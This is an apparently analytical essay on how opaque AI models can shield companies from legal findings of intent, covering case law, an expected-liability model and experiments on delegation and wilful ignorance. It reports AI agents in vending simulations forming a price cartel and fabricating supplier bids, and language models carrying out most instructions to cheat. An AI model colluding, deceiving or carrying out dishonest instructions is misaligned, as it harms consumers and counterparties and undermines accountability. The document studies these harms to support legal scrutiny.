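# Using opaque AI models to avoid legal findings of intent

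## What intent requirements ask and what makes a model opaque

An intent requirement is a rule that makes people or companies liable for a harm only if they meant it, knew of it or agreed to it with someone else. Laws against price fixing, fraud, market manipulation and many forms of discrimination have one, as do laws against most serious crimes. Legislators and judges wrote these rules for human decisions, but companies now use machine-learning models, programs that derive a decision rule from data, to make many such decisions. Some of these models are opaque, meaning that the person who needs to know the reasons for an output cannot work them out. The deployer (the company or person that uses a model in its own decisions) may then cause a forbidden result while nobody can show that a human intended it. Strategic opacity is choosing or keeping an opaque model because of that protection.

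Two hypothetical managers run vending machines in competition with other firms. The first emails his rivals to propose that they all charge $3 for a bottle of water, and they agree. The second gives an AI model control of her prices and correspondence and tells it only to maximize profit. The model writes to her rivals and they also settle on $3, so her customers pay the same price as his. A prosecutor can read the first manager's email to the jury, but the evidence against the second is an instruction that almost any business might give its staff.

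Something close to her case has happened in simulation. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had several models run competing vending businesses for a simulated year. It told them to maximize their final bank balance, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel with its competitors. Futurism reported that the price of water rose to $3 and that the model wrote, "My pricing coordination worked!" TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that a later model, Claude Opus 5, set a record mean balance of $11,182 and fabricated supplier bids. These runs show that a bare profit instruction can be enough to produce a cartel, but because the rivals were simulated, they are weak evidence of how often this would happen in a live market.

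### The ladder of mental states

The *Model Penal Code*, a template for state statutes that the American Law Institute drafted, is the usual reference point in US criminal law. It defines four states of mind. The examples below all concern a trader whose program pushes a price down by placing large orders and canceling them.

| State of mind | What the Code asks for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The result is the person's conscious object | The trader sets up the program in order to push the price down |
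| Knowledge | The person is aware that the result is practically certain | The trader cares only about profit but knows the cancelled orders will push the price down |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in gross deviation from what a law-abiding person would do | A trial run moved the price; the trader saw this and carried on |
| Negligence | The person should be aware of such a risk, and missing it is a gross deviation from reasonable care | The trader never did a trial run, though any careful trader would have |

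Proof of a higher state also satisfies a requirement for a lower one. If a statute names no state of mind, the Code sets recklessness as the minimum. The distinction between recklessness and negligence is the important one for a deployer, because the top three states all require something that was actually in a person's mind, while negligence requires only something that should have been there.

The difference between one level of intent and the next can add years to a prison sentence. Charles Borden pleaded guilty to possessing a gun as a felon, which carried a maximum of ten years. Three earlier violent felonies would have replaced that maximum with a fifteen-year minimum, but one of the three offenses at issue was an assault that required only recklessness. In *Borden v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that this assault did not count as a violent felony, as The ALI Adviser's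 *U.S. Supreme Court Cites Model Penal Code* recounts. Justice Kagan's plurality opinion reasoned that reckless and negligent people show too little concern for a risk, while purpose and knowledge involve "a deliberate choice with full awareness of consequent harm." Justice Kavanaugh, dissenting, pointed out that recklessness about consequences is generally enough for criminal liability. Both are right about the law as it stands, so the required mental state has to be checked statute by statute.

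Fraud law requires a guilty state of mind called scienter, usually intent or recklessness. An executive has scienter if he tells investors that a drug trial succeeded when he knows it failed, but not if his laboratory deceived him about the result. In the United States, both private suits and prosecutions for securities fraud require scienter.

Firms break Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US statute against price fixing, only if they have an agreement, meaning a shared commitment. A requirement of discriminatory intent is met when a decision-maker treated someone worse because of a protected trait such as race or sex.

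### How courts infer a state of mind

Nobody can observe a state of mind, so courts mostly infer it from circumstantial evidence. The fullest account of how this method fails for AI is *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, by the lawyer Yavar Bathaee (2018). The paper lists the usual evidence: emails and recorded calls, testimony, and conduct people tend to engage in only when they have something to hide, such as intimidating a witness.

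The prosecution of Michael Coscia, a high-speed commodities trader, shows how prosecutors can combine these materials. They accused him of spoofing, which means trying to influence other traders by placing orders one plans to cancel. His programmer, Jeremiah Park, testified that Coscia had asked for programs that would act "like a decoy" and that the programs cancelled the large orders under set conditions, such as after a certain number of milliseconds. Coscia's trading also supported the accusation, since his ratio of orders to completed trades was 1,600 percent, against 91 percent for other market participants. The jury convicted him, and a federal appeals court upheld the verdict in 2017.

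Now suppose that Coscia had asked Park for a neural network and trained it on past market data to make money. In the emails, Coscia would have asked for profit. Park could testify truthfully that he never designed the program to spoof, because in machine learning the programmer writes the learning procedure and the program derives the trading rule from the data. The trades would still be on record, but they would be poor evidence of what Coscia wanted. Bathaee imagines a defendant who can point to tens of thousands of legitimate transactions for every dozen or so withdrawn orders. The network might simply have learned from past data that prices tended to rise when someone placed and withdrew orders.

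Even when a model is opaque, people choose its objective, its data, and the accounts and tools it can use. Bathaee accepts that a court can examine the goals they set and the means they allowed. What people learn after launch can also change their level of fault. A deployer who receives a complaint about cancelled orders and leaves the program running has probably moved from negligence to recklessness or a more culpable mental state.

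Bathaee was writing about systems that cannot communicate their reasons, but a language model can describe its conduct in writing, as the vending agent did with its price coordination. A plaintiff could use that statement as good evidence of what the model did, although a model's description of its own behaviour may be wrong. The statement is evidence of what the deployer knew only if somebody at the company read it.

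### Effect, basis and gatekeeping intent

Intent requirements do not all ask the same question, and Bathaee sorts them into three kinds.

Effect intent tests are the strictest intent requirement. They come from market manipulation claims in securities and commodities law, and they require that the person was aiming at the unlawful result. One federal court in Illinois required a "conscious object" of influencing prices and held that knowing one's actions might affect the market was not enough. Bathaee imagines a trading model with access to news feeds, price data and a Twitter account, whose only objective is profit. It learns to retweet news articles around the time of its trades and to place and withdraw orders quickly. A stock collapses, the model profits, and investors sue. The designer says that the retweeting surprised him, and he may well be telling the truth. He could have forbidden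 it in advance, but failing to do so looks like negligence, which does not satisfy this test.

Under a basis intent test, a court examines a person's reasons. Courts use these tests in constitutional law when a government has to justify a measure, in antitrust law when a monopolist has to give a business reason for refusing to deal with a competitor, and in securities law when a company publishes an opinion. Under the Supreme Court's 2015 *Omnicare* decision, a sincere opinion is not a false statement merely because it turns out to be wrong, but it can mislead investors if it leaves out important facts about how the speaker formed it. Bathaee gives the example of a bank that uses a model to appraise the houses behind its mortgage securities. An investor suspects that the model ignored the houses' square footage. The bank replies that the model received the square footage, but no one can show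 how much weight the model gave it. Bathaee concludes that the bank would be "functionally immune" from suits over omissions.

That conclusion seems too strong as a general rule, because it assumes, as Bathaee says in a footnote, that the bank designed and tested the model properly. The Court in *Omnicare* thought a company could mislead by declaring its conduct lawful without having consulted a lawyer. Stating an appraisal from a model that nobody tested seems rather similar.

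Gatekeeping intent tests keep a claim out of court unless the claimant can show intent at the start. The leading case, *Washington v. Davis* (1976), holds that a neutral law that burdens one race more heavily does not violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection unless there is evidence of discriminatory intent. Bathaee describes a judge who follows the recommendations of a sentencing model that was trained on racially biased sentences and relies heavily on zip codes, which correlate with race. The judge has no discriminatory intent, so a defendant can show only the pattern of outcomes. Many such cases would end before discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit when each side can compel the other to hand over documents and data. No expert would then examine the model.

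This last category overlaps with effect intent, since intent under *Davis* also depends on what someone was trying to do. It differs in timing, because an opaque model weakens a claim most when the claimant has to allege intent before seeing any evidence.

### Weak and strong black boxes

How badly these tests fail depends on how opaque the model is. Bathaee defines a strong black box as a model for which no one can determine how it reached a decision, which information was decisive, or even how its variables rank in importance, and analysing its outputs afterwards does not help. A weak black box is also opaque, but an investigator can probe it to get a loose ranking of the variables.

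Even that ranking may prove little. A zip code might rank third in importance overall, yet decide one defendant's sentence and make no difference to another's, because its effect depends on everything else in the file. A high rank for zip codes also doesn't show why anyone chose the model.

Bathaee calls both types idealizations, and strong black boxes in the full sense are probably uncommon. Anyone who can run a copy of a model can change one input, hold the others fixed and see whether the decision changes. Bathaee describes this experiment when he discusses an investor who has kept a snapshot of a model from the day of a decision. A model can therefore be a weak black box to someone with a working copy and a strong one to everyone else. His proposed remedy treats opacity as a matter of degree, with liability set on a sliding scale according to how transparent the model was and how closely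 it was supervised.

### Where the opacity comes from

A model may be opaque because it is technically complex, because someone is keeping it secret, or because the deployer never tested it or kept records. These causes differ in how much anyone can reduce the opacity and in what they imply about the deployer's state of mind, so much legal writing is wrong to treat them as one problem.

Technical complexity is the familiar source of opacity. A neural network spreads each decision over thousands or more simple units, and no single unit holds a readable part of the reasoning. Less elaborate methods can be just as hard to follow. A support vector machine sorts cases by finding the boundary that best separates two groups. With two variables the boundary is a line and with three it is a plane, but with a thousand no one can picture it. Chesterman (2020), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, distinguishes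 systems that are merely complicated, which an expert can explain to a court, from "naturally" opaque ones such as deep learning models, which may be impossible to explain in a way humans can follow.

Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that the problem of opacity is overstated. A deployer can disclose what the system optimizes, what data trained it, and how its errors fall across different groups without explaining any single output. Cofone and Strandburg also point out that the decision-maker picks the algorithm, and so controls how opaque it is, and that a more explainable one often performs only slightly worse. The loss varies by task, though, and a deployer that measures a large gain from a more opaque model has an honest reason to use it.

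Secrecy is easier to remove, at least in principle. A Wisconsin judge cited Eric Loomis's score on COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, when sentencing him to six years in prison. The program's owner treated the algorithm as a trade secret, so neither Loomis nor his lawyer could see how it had produced the score. Chesterman observes that a court order can deal with this kind of opacity, but courts are not always willing to issue one. The Wisconsin Supreme Court found no violation of Loomis's rights and accepted a written warning to judges as a sufficient safeguard. An order for source code alone would also not be enough. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) explains that a machine-learning system's source code reveals the learning method but not the rule the system learned. A plaintiff needs the trained model and preferably its data too.

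Opacity that comes from failing to test a model or keep records is the easiest kind to prevent, but often the hardest to repair afterwards. Amazon once built a model to screen job applicants' CVs, and testing showed that it disadvantaged women. Without the test, the model would have been just as biased, but Amazon would have known less about it. If a deployer overwrites a model every week and keeps no copies, an expert who arrives two years later can't test the version that was in use at the time. Kroll and colleagues argue that engineers can design a system to leave evidence for later review, and that the tools available at the design stage are far more powerful than anything added later. They add that choosing to deploy a system nobody can interpret is itself a design decision.

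These differences matter a great deal for an intent requirement. A deployer with a secret model may know why the model behaves as it does, and the other side can obtain that knowledge through discovery. With a truly inscrutable model, there may be no such knowledge to find. When a deployer could have run a test and did not, the knowledge is missing because someone decided not to test, and there may be emails and witnesses that show that decision.

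## How an opaque model lowers the risk of being found to have intended harm

An employer uses a neural network to rank applicants for sales jobs, and the network ranks women below men with similar records. A rejected applicant sues for disparate treatment, the kind of discrimination claim that requires proof of intent. The network's opacity can damage her case in four ways, each weakening a different part of her claim. The employer could not predict the rankings, it gave the network a goal but no method, nobody wrote down reasons for the rejections, and the employer can resist her attempts to inspect the network.

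### The four channels

An employer that cannot predict how the network will rank people may honestly lack the awareness of the harm that knowledge and recklessness require. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes a similar difficulty in holding technology companies responsible for AI agents, because no individual intends or foresees the harm. This protection does not extend to negligence. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that using an unpredictable system can itself be negligent if users can foresee that it may lead to danger. The protection also wears off, because after a year the employer can count how many women the network rejected and forecast the next year's figures fairly well without understanding how it ranks people.

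Giving the network a goal but no method weakens the link between what people at the company wanted and what happened. Suppose the employer had given a human recruiter the same goal, to find people who would sell a lot, and he had turned women away because of their sex. Under respondeat superior, the doctrine that holds employers liable for what their employees do at work, a court could attribute his intent to the company. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2019) explains that the inquiry "quickly aborts" when an algorithm does the job, because an algorithm is not an employee and has no mental state of its own. Opacity matters because the employer could have read a transparent model's method before approving it, and a court would want to know why the employer approved a method that penalized women.

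Prosecutors may charge the person closest to the machine instead of the company. *Operational Agency* (2026) gives the example of a fatal 2018 crash involving a self-driving Uber test vehicle. Prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" and charged the safety driver. The case shows that a company can face less legal risk than its safety driver, but it was a single decision and is not evidence that Uber chose opaque software to avoid prosecution.

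An opaque model weakens the circumstantial evidence of intent because it doesn't record reasons. Managers who choose between applicants leave emails and can testify, but a network that ranks ten thousand people overnight may leave only scores. This matters most when a court has to examine the reasons for a decision. A manager who picked the network because he expected it to reject women has the same intent as one who rejected them himself, but there is less evidence to prove it. AI agents built on language models may leave some record of their reasons, provided that the employer keeps the logs of what they write.

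A model that is hard to inspect weakens every part of the claim because it keeps evidence from the claimant. The employer may reply that nobody can explain the network, or that it is the vendor's trade secret. Cofone and Strandburg observe that technical complexity gives decision-makers additional "cover" for withholding information that outsiders could understand.

A further excuse for keeping a model secret is that people would "game the system" if they knew how it worked. In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, Cofone and Strandburg (2019) found that this danger is real only in a narrow range of cases. Applicants must be able to change something the model measures, the change must be worth the effort or expense, and it must raise their scores without making them better candidates. An applicant might add fashionable words to her CV, but she can't change the employer's choice of objective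 or training data, so the fear of gaming is no reason to hide those.

Resistance can also prevent a lawsuit from starting. Each rejected applicant sees only her own rejection, while the employer sees all of them. Cofone and Strandburg use this point to explain why competitors find decision systems hard to reverse engineer, but it applies equally to victims. A woman who doesn't know that the network turned down most of the other women has little reason to call a lawyer.

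When a person gives a model only a goal and cannot predict how the model will pursue it, there may be no human who formed the guilty intent. If somebody did form it, that intent can stay hidden because records are missing and the model is hard to inspect.

### The deployer's choice

A simple model shows when this protection is worth paying for. Let L be the penalty, d the chance that someone detects the harm and brings a case, and q the chance that the court then finds intent. The deployer's expected liability is L × d × q. Let T stand for a transparent model, O for an opaque one, and c for whatever the deployer gives up by using the opaque one, such as accuracy, license fees or the ability to fix mistakes. Opacity pays if

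L(d_T·q_T − d_O·q_O) > c

The left side is the saving in expected liability. The numbers below are illustrative, with a penalty of $100 million and a cost of $5 million throughout.

| Case | d_T | q_T | d_O | q_O | Saving from opacity | After the $5m cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opacity makes intent hard to prove | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | $15m | $10m gain |
| Courts find intent more readily | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | $3m | $2m loss |
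| Intent no longer matters | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 1 | $0 | $5m loss |
| Intent no longer matters, but opacity hides the harm | 0.3 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | $10m | $5m gain |

In the opening case, expected liability is $18 million with the transparent model and $3 million with the opaque one. If courts become willing to infer intent from other evidence and q_O rises to 0.5, the saving shrinks to $3 million and no longer covers the cost. With these numbers, the saving falls below the cost once q_O passes about 0.43, so courts would not have to treat the two models identically to remove the financial advantage of opacity.

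If intent is irrelevant, as under strict liability, both values of q are 1. The opaque model then saves nothing, provided that victims and regulators are equally likely to discover the harm under either model. If opacity cuts the chance of detection from 0.3 to 0.2, the opaque model saves $10 million. Abolishing the intent requirement is therefore not enough to remove the saving when the opaque model also makes the injury harder to detect.

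Heavier penalties don't solve the problem either. In the opening case, a penalty of $30 million would make opacity worth $4.5 million, slightly less than it costs. At $100 million, opacity would be worth three times its cost, and at $200 million, six times. Raising the penalty makes the harm more expensive for both kinds of deployer, but it also gives them a stronger reason to prefer the opaque model.

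This argument rests on strong assumptions. The formula treats the harm as the same under both models, but an employer with a transparent model might notice the problem and correct it before anyone sued. For a company that would act on what it learned, the formula overstates the appeal of opacity. It also assumes that the deployer cares only about expected cost and knows the probabilities, which no real company knows precisely. Finally, it treats liability as all or nothing, which leaves out negligence suits, settlements and bad publicity.

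The formula also treats d and q as independent, but they probably aren't. Lawyers and prosecutors decide whether to bring a case partly based on whether they think they can win. If intent is hard to prove against users of opaque models, fewer people will try, and d_O will fall along with q_O. This would make opacity more valuable than the opening case suggests. However, a judge or jury may find it suspicious that a company cannot explain its own decisions, which would make opacity less valuable. The formula is a guide to which changes in the law would help, but it doesn't measure how large the advantage is in practice.

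### Strategic secrecy

The formula describes a company that weighs transparency against its own legal exposure. Cofone and Strandburg explain why one should expect companies to do this even if no one is malicious. They treat it as a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the agent) acts for another (the principal), knows more than the principal, and has interests of its own. A public agency is clearly an agent of the public. Cofone and Strandburg argue that a private employer or lender is one too, for certain purposes, because laws against discrimination and similar abuses give it duties toward the public.

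Such an agent can serve itself in two ways. It can design the system around a cheap or convenient measure whose errors harm other people, and it can refuse to explain how the system works when someone asks. Disclosure exposes the company to liability, embarrassment and competition, while most of the benefit goes to applicants and the public. Cofone and Strandburg therefore expect decision-makers to overstate the risks of gaming and the importance of trade secrets. They add that designers "may strategically choose technically opaque systems" for tasks that transparent ones could perform nearly as well.

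That last possibility is strategic opacity in the full sense, though Cofone and Strandburg also consider costs other than legal liability. A company may hide its model mainly from competitors and get protection from lawsuits as a side effect. They also predict companies' behavior from their incentives, which are weaker evidence than actual conduct. Behavioral experiments on delegation and deliberate ignorance can test part of their account.

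Cofone and Strandburg also argue that automation moves discretion to the people who design or buy the system, so courts should look for intent there. In their account of Amazon, biased managers made individual hiring decisions, and other people later made a single decision to train a model on the resulting data. Even if an applicant can't find out why the model rejected her, she can still ask why Amazon trained it on those records.

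### Agency laundering

Philosophers have described a related wrong that doesn't depend on the legal rules. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, call it agency laundering, by analogy with mixing illegal cash into the takings of an honest business. Under their definition, someone launders their agency when five conditions hold:

1. They are morally responsible for some area of activity.
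2. They ensure that another process, person or entity plays a causal part in it.
3. They ascribe morally relevant qualities to what that process does, such as neutrality or reliability.
4. By doing so they obscure the extent of their own causal role.
5. As a result, they fail to account adequately for events for which they are responsible.

In Rubel and colleagues' main example, which doesn't involve a computer, the chair of a university department wants to abolish a subject and has the power to do so, but would rather not face its supporters. The chair appoints a committee of people who also want to abolish it, and tells the protesters that the committee made the decision. In a second version, the chair also knows how any committee would vote, but appoints one out of a sincere commitment to democratic government. Rubel and colleagues say that only the first chair launders agency. The second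 gives people the account they are owed of the decision to delegate.

This comparison applies quite well to the employer. If the employer adopts the network to replace recruiters' arbitrary judgments, says so, and takes responsibility for that choice, it is like the democratic chair. If it expects the network to reject women and then tells them that the algorithm decided, it is like the chair with the sham committee.

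The Houston school district is a harder case. It used a scoring system called EVAAS to decide which teachers to dismiss. The scores were so interdependent that checking one meant recalculating them all, which was too costly in practice. The district defended EVAAS as a reliable measure of student progress, but student progress is not the same as a teacher's contribution to it. Rubel and colleagues conclude that the district gave the dismissed teachers a faulty account of why they had lost their jobs, which they classify as laundering. This doesn't show that the district chose EVAAS because nobody could check it, since school officials may have believed in the scores.

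Rubel and colleagues leave open whether laundering has to be intentional, so their concept is broader than strategic opacity. The two overlap most in what they call preemptive laundering, where someone sets up a system expressly to avoid being held to account. They also think that using opacity as an excuse afterwards can be laundering. A company that sells a robotic toy without testing whether it might knock over a toddler cannot excuse itself by saying that machine learning is unpredictable, because it decided to sell the toy and can explain that decision.

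However, a moral duty to explain oneself has limited force in court. Where the law requires intent, the claimant has to prove the employer's state of mind, and the employer may win by giving her no explanation to challenge. The concept of agency laundering describes what is wrong with the employer's conduct even when she cannot prove intent, but it does not provide that proof.

### Whether algorithms make intent easier to prove

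Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that proving discrimination will be easier with algorithms, "or at least it should be, and can be made to be." Their argument starts with how opaque people are. A recruiter accused of discrimination may lie, and even an honest one may not know why he preferred one applicant to another.

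They point out that a hiring system contains two algorithms. The trainer learns from data about past employees and produces the screener, which scores new applicants. Whoever builds the trainer must choose an outcome to predict, the information it may use and the past workers it will learn from. These choices can leave files that a lawyer can demand. An expert with a copy of the screener can also test it by changing one input at a time, which no one can do with a recruiter.

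Suppose the employer told the trainer to predict punctual attendance, on which women happened to score worse. The employer says it values punctuality above everything else, but its past performance reviews and promotions show that it rewarded sales and hardly ever mentioned punctuality. Kleinberg and colleagues regard this contradiction as the "smoking gun", and it is much easier to obtain than a confession.

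They also answer Bathaee, whom they cite when discussing the fear that anything could happen inside the black box. They reply that once the outcome, inputs and training procedure are fixed, the data determine the rest. If the employer secretly tampered with the screener, an outside expert could retrain it from the same materials and see whether the result was noticeably better. This reply is convincing for the kind of system they have in mind, which makes a defined prediction from a fixed set of data.

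The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Kleinberg and colleagues compare an algorithm with a human decision-maker, while the argument for strategic opacity is about opaque models versus transparent ones. A well-documented neural network could easily put an employer at more risk of a finding of intent than a recruiter's private hunches would, but at less risk than a model whose rule anyone could read.

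Kleinberg and colleagues' argument also depends on access to an algorithm's components, including the training data, which they say companies must store and make available for examination. They concede that many companies may not be storing them now, especially where data arrive continuously and in huge volumes, as in web search. Vendors also have commercial reasons to keep their products secret. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that without appropriate safeguards, detecting discrimination could become even harder than it is today. In terms of the formula, they describe how the law could raise q_O but do not claim that it has done so.

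Whether an objective is evidence of intent also depends on what kind it is. An employer can choose sales, punctuality, hours worked or managers' ratings, and because these objectives differ in how they affect women, its choice may be evidence of intent. But when a trading model trained only to maximize profit learns to manipulate prices, a complete record of the objective helps the defense by showing that the firm asked only for something lawful.

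Kleinberg and colleagues are right about a hiring or lending model that stays fixed, provided the company has kept the data and the claimant can get them. Bathaee's argument is stronger when a model with an innocent goal finds an unlawful method on its own, when the company has overwritten the version in question, or when the claimant has to allege intent before she can see any files. Even when the claimant can get the records, they will usually be better proof that sex affected the rankings than that anyone intended it to.

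### Telling strategic opacity from other reasons

Most companies that use opaque models probably do so for ordinary reasons. The model may be more accurate or cheaper, or it may have come with the software. Kleinberg and colleagues note that public agencies often lack the staff to build such systems and buy them from vendors that don't want to reveal how the systems work.

Strategic opacity differs from these cases because the deployer would not have chosen the opaque model if opacity had given it no legal protection. When the opaque model is better or cheaper overall, c is negative and the deployer would have chosen it anyway. When c is positive, something else must explain the choice. That could be protection from lawsuits, but it could also be secrecy from competitors or a mistaken belief that the opaque model worked better.

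Diamantis (2022), in *Employed Algorithms*, asserts that some corporations have already discovered the gap in the law and are rapidly automating to limit their liability. That is a claim about motive, and the speed of automation can't establish it, because companies also automate to save on wages. Better evidence would come from inside the company:

- **Performance tests.** A company that compared the two kinds of model, found no gain from the opaque one and chose it anyway has some explaining to do.
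- **Messages about liability.** An email recommending a model because nobody could reconstruct its decisions would be close to conclusive. The most revealing discussions may be with lawyers, though, and legal privilege often protects those.
- **Changes in record-keeping.** It is suspicious if a company stops keeping logs just after a complaint, or keeps detailed logs for improving sales and none for decisions that might end in court.
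- **Reactions to a confidential inspection.** A company that really fears its competitors should be able to accept a neutral expert who is bound to secrecy. If it refuses that as well, trade secrecy is probably not the whole reason.

Researchers could also compare companies. If companies choose opaque models to reduce their liability, those models should be more common in businesses where claimants must prove intent than in similar businesses where they don't have to, after accounting for differences in accuracy and cost. Such a pattern would be evidence about an industry, but it would not prove any one defendant's motive.

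Deployers will often have mixed motives. A bank might adopt a neural network because it predicts defaults slightly better, while its lawyers also welcome its opacity. The formula does not include motive, so in the opening case the deployer saves $15 million whether or not it wanted the legal protection. A rule that punishes only deliberate opacity would therefore leave the advantage to deployers who chose an opaque model for another reason, or who can plausibly claim they did.

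## Evidence that people and companies use delegation and ignorance this way

Using an opaque model can save a company money, but that doesn't show that any company chooses one for that reason. Experiments give fairly good support to the claim that people cheat more when a machine does the cheating for them. Evidence from New York City suggests that companies avoid creating knowledge that could hurt them in court. The claim that companies choose opaque models for legal reasons has the least support.

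### Cheating through a machine

The most direct experiments on delegation come from Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for every point reported, so anyone who reported ten sixes made 60 cents. Some people reported the rolls themselves. The others had a machine report for them, and they instructed it in one of three ways:

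- **Rules.** They told the machine which number to report for each possible roll.
- **Training data.** They picked one of three sets of example reports, which were honest, sometimes inflated or always six.
- **A goal.** They set a seven-position dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

| Who reported, and on what instructions | Share of participants who were honest |
|---|---|
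| The participant | 95% |
| A machine following explicit rules | about 75% |
| A machine trained on chosen examples | about 50% |
| A machine given only a goal | about 15% |

The first study had 597 participants. In the second, 801 participants could choose whether to delegate, and the results among those who delegated were nearly the same.

The goal-setting result matters most for intent requirements. A participant who tells the machine to report a six whenever the die shows a two has left a written instruction to lie, while one who turns the dial to profit has asked only for money. The two vending-machine managers differed in the same way. In the experiment, turning the dial to profit is still evidence of an intent to cheat, because the real rolls added up to 35 and the machine could earn more than 35 cents only by misreporting them. An ordinary business instruction to maximize profit is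 much weaker evidence of that intent.

The 15 percent figure depends on a strict definition of honesty, because only one of the seven dial positions counted as honest. A participant who moved the dial one notch towards profit was classed as a partial cheater. The main findings held when Köbis and colleagues repeated the analysis with the numbers the machines reported, but the ranking of the four methods is probably more reliable than the exact gaps between them. The stakes were also tiny, and lying carried no penalty.

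One result from the second study counts against strategic opacity. The researchers had predicted that more people would delegate when they could give the machine vague instructions, but about half delegated whichever kind of instructions they could give. People took advantage of deniability when they had it but did not seek it out, whereas a company that chooses an opaque model for protection is seeking it out. A supplementary study points the other way. When participants could pick an agent after seeing its past reports, they preferred dishonest agents, and they were more willing to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

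Köbis and colleagues also had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and for a language model. About a quarter asked for some dishonesty, and they asked for no more of it from the model than from the human. A later version of the experiment, about declaring income for tax, found only a small difference between requests to the two. Across the two tasks, human agents carried out roughly 25 to 40 percent of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. The four language models, all since superseded, carried out roughly 60 to 95 percent. A company that replaces an employee with a model may therefore lose someone who would have refused, and a potential witness like Coscia's programmer.

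Delegation does not always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found that people cooperated more when they delegated their decisions in a game about avoiding a shared loss. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants who could secretly let a language model decide for them did so about 41 percent of the time, yet payoffs hardly changed. These games tested cooperation rather than lying. Delegation seems to encourage misconduct mainly when it lets people avoid asking for it explicitly.

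### Choosing not to know

*Seemingly altruistic behavior and strategic ignorance in a dictator game* describes the 2007 experiment by Dana, Weber and Kuang that began research on chosen ignorance. Participants could take $5 and give another person $5, or take $6 and give the other person $1. When they could see both payoffs, 26 percent took the $6. In another version, participants saw only their own payoffs and had to ask to see the other person's. Only 56 percent asked, and the share of selfish choices rose to 63 percent.

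Later studies confirm the effect but usually find a smaller one. *Ignorance by choice*, a meta-analysis by Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, covered 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. It found that 40 percent of people avoided easily available information about how their choices affected others, and that altruistic behavior fell by 15.6 percentage points as a result. *Moral wiggle room and group favoritism among political partisans*, a 2024 experiment, found that about two-thirds of participants stayed ignorant and that selfish choices rose by about 21 percentage points.

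People sometimes choose not to know, but their motives are less certain. In a 2026 study, *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, 22.5 percent chose ignorance when dividing money between themselves and a charity, where not knowing could excuse selfishness. When the decision set fairness against efficiency and didn't affect their own money, 20.4 percent still chose ignorance. Most of the ignorance in that study therefore can't have been an excuse for taking more money. Similarly, we can't infer an employer's motive just from the fact that it never tested its hiring model.

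*No Moral Wiggle Room in an Experimental Corruption Game* reports no such effect for bribery. One possible explanation it discusses is that some people may not see taking the largest available bribe as a serious breach of a norm, and so need no excuse. The experiments mostly measure how people protect their conscience or reputation, and they don't test whether people seek protection from legal liability. A trader at a company who sees nothing wrong with aggressive tactics may still want that protection, even without feeling any need for a moral excuse.

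An experiment with AI predictions is closer to a deployer's situation. Rand (2026), in *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough*, reports that the economist Alex Chan recruited 2,512 people to act as loan officers and review pairs of real $10,000 loan requests from unemployed borrowers. An AI model rated one borrower in each pair as low risk and the other as high risk. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, about 80 percent of participants chose to see the predictions, but only about 45 percent chose to see the explanations for them.

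In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants who were offered a larger bonus if the borrower repaid were more eager than the others to see an AI model's predictions, but more likely to skip the explanations. They were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip them in a condition that drew attention to fairness. This difference nearly disappeared when Chan replaced the borrowers' race and sex with arbitrary details. Participants who learned that the model penalized non-white or female borrowers were more likely to override it. Those who skipped the explanation could follow a profitable recommendation without finding out whether it was discriminatory.

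This is good evidence that pay can make people avoid a free explanation. It is weaker evidence about choosing a model that gives no explanation, because Chan's participants did not select the model. A second experiment suggests that managers may also neglect explanations innocently, because they underestimate their value. When Chan gave participants free information that made an explanation more useful, the amount they would pay for the explanation fell by 25.6 percent. It rose only after he walked them through why the information and the explanation were useful together.

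### How outsiders judge the company

Public reaction affects a company's legal risk too, because angry people are more likely to complain and a jury may have to decide what the company intended. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (Bigman et al., 2022) reports eight studies about sex discrimination in hiring. Participants felt less outrage when an algorithm had discriminated than when a person had, largely because they did not see the algorithm as prejudiced. They were also less likely to find the company legally liable. If real victims and jurors react the same way, automation lowers both the chance of a lawsuit and the chance of losing it. But survey participants don't hear expert witnesses or a judge's instructions, so their answers are only a rough guide to verdicts.

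Bigman and colleagues compared algorithms with people, so their results don't show whether an opaque algorithm provokes less anger than a transparent one. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) reports an experiment in which about 200 participants considered a hiring decision more unfair when it came with a discriminatory explanation than when it came with none. A company with a biased model may be better off saying nothing than telling the truth. The paper points out that real employers would avoid giving an openly discriminatory explanation because it is illegal in many places, so in practice their choice may be between silence and a more respectable-sounding reason.

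### New York City's audit law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that rely heavily on automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The audit compares how often a tool selects people of different races and sexes. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 40/50, or 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible disparate impact, the kind of discrimination that requires no proof of intent. The law does not ban tools that score below 0.8, but employers must publish the ratio, which a claimant could use against them.

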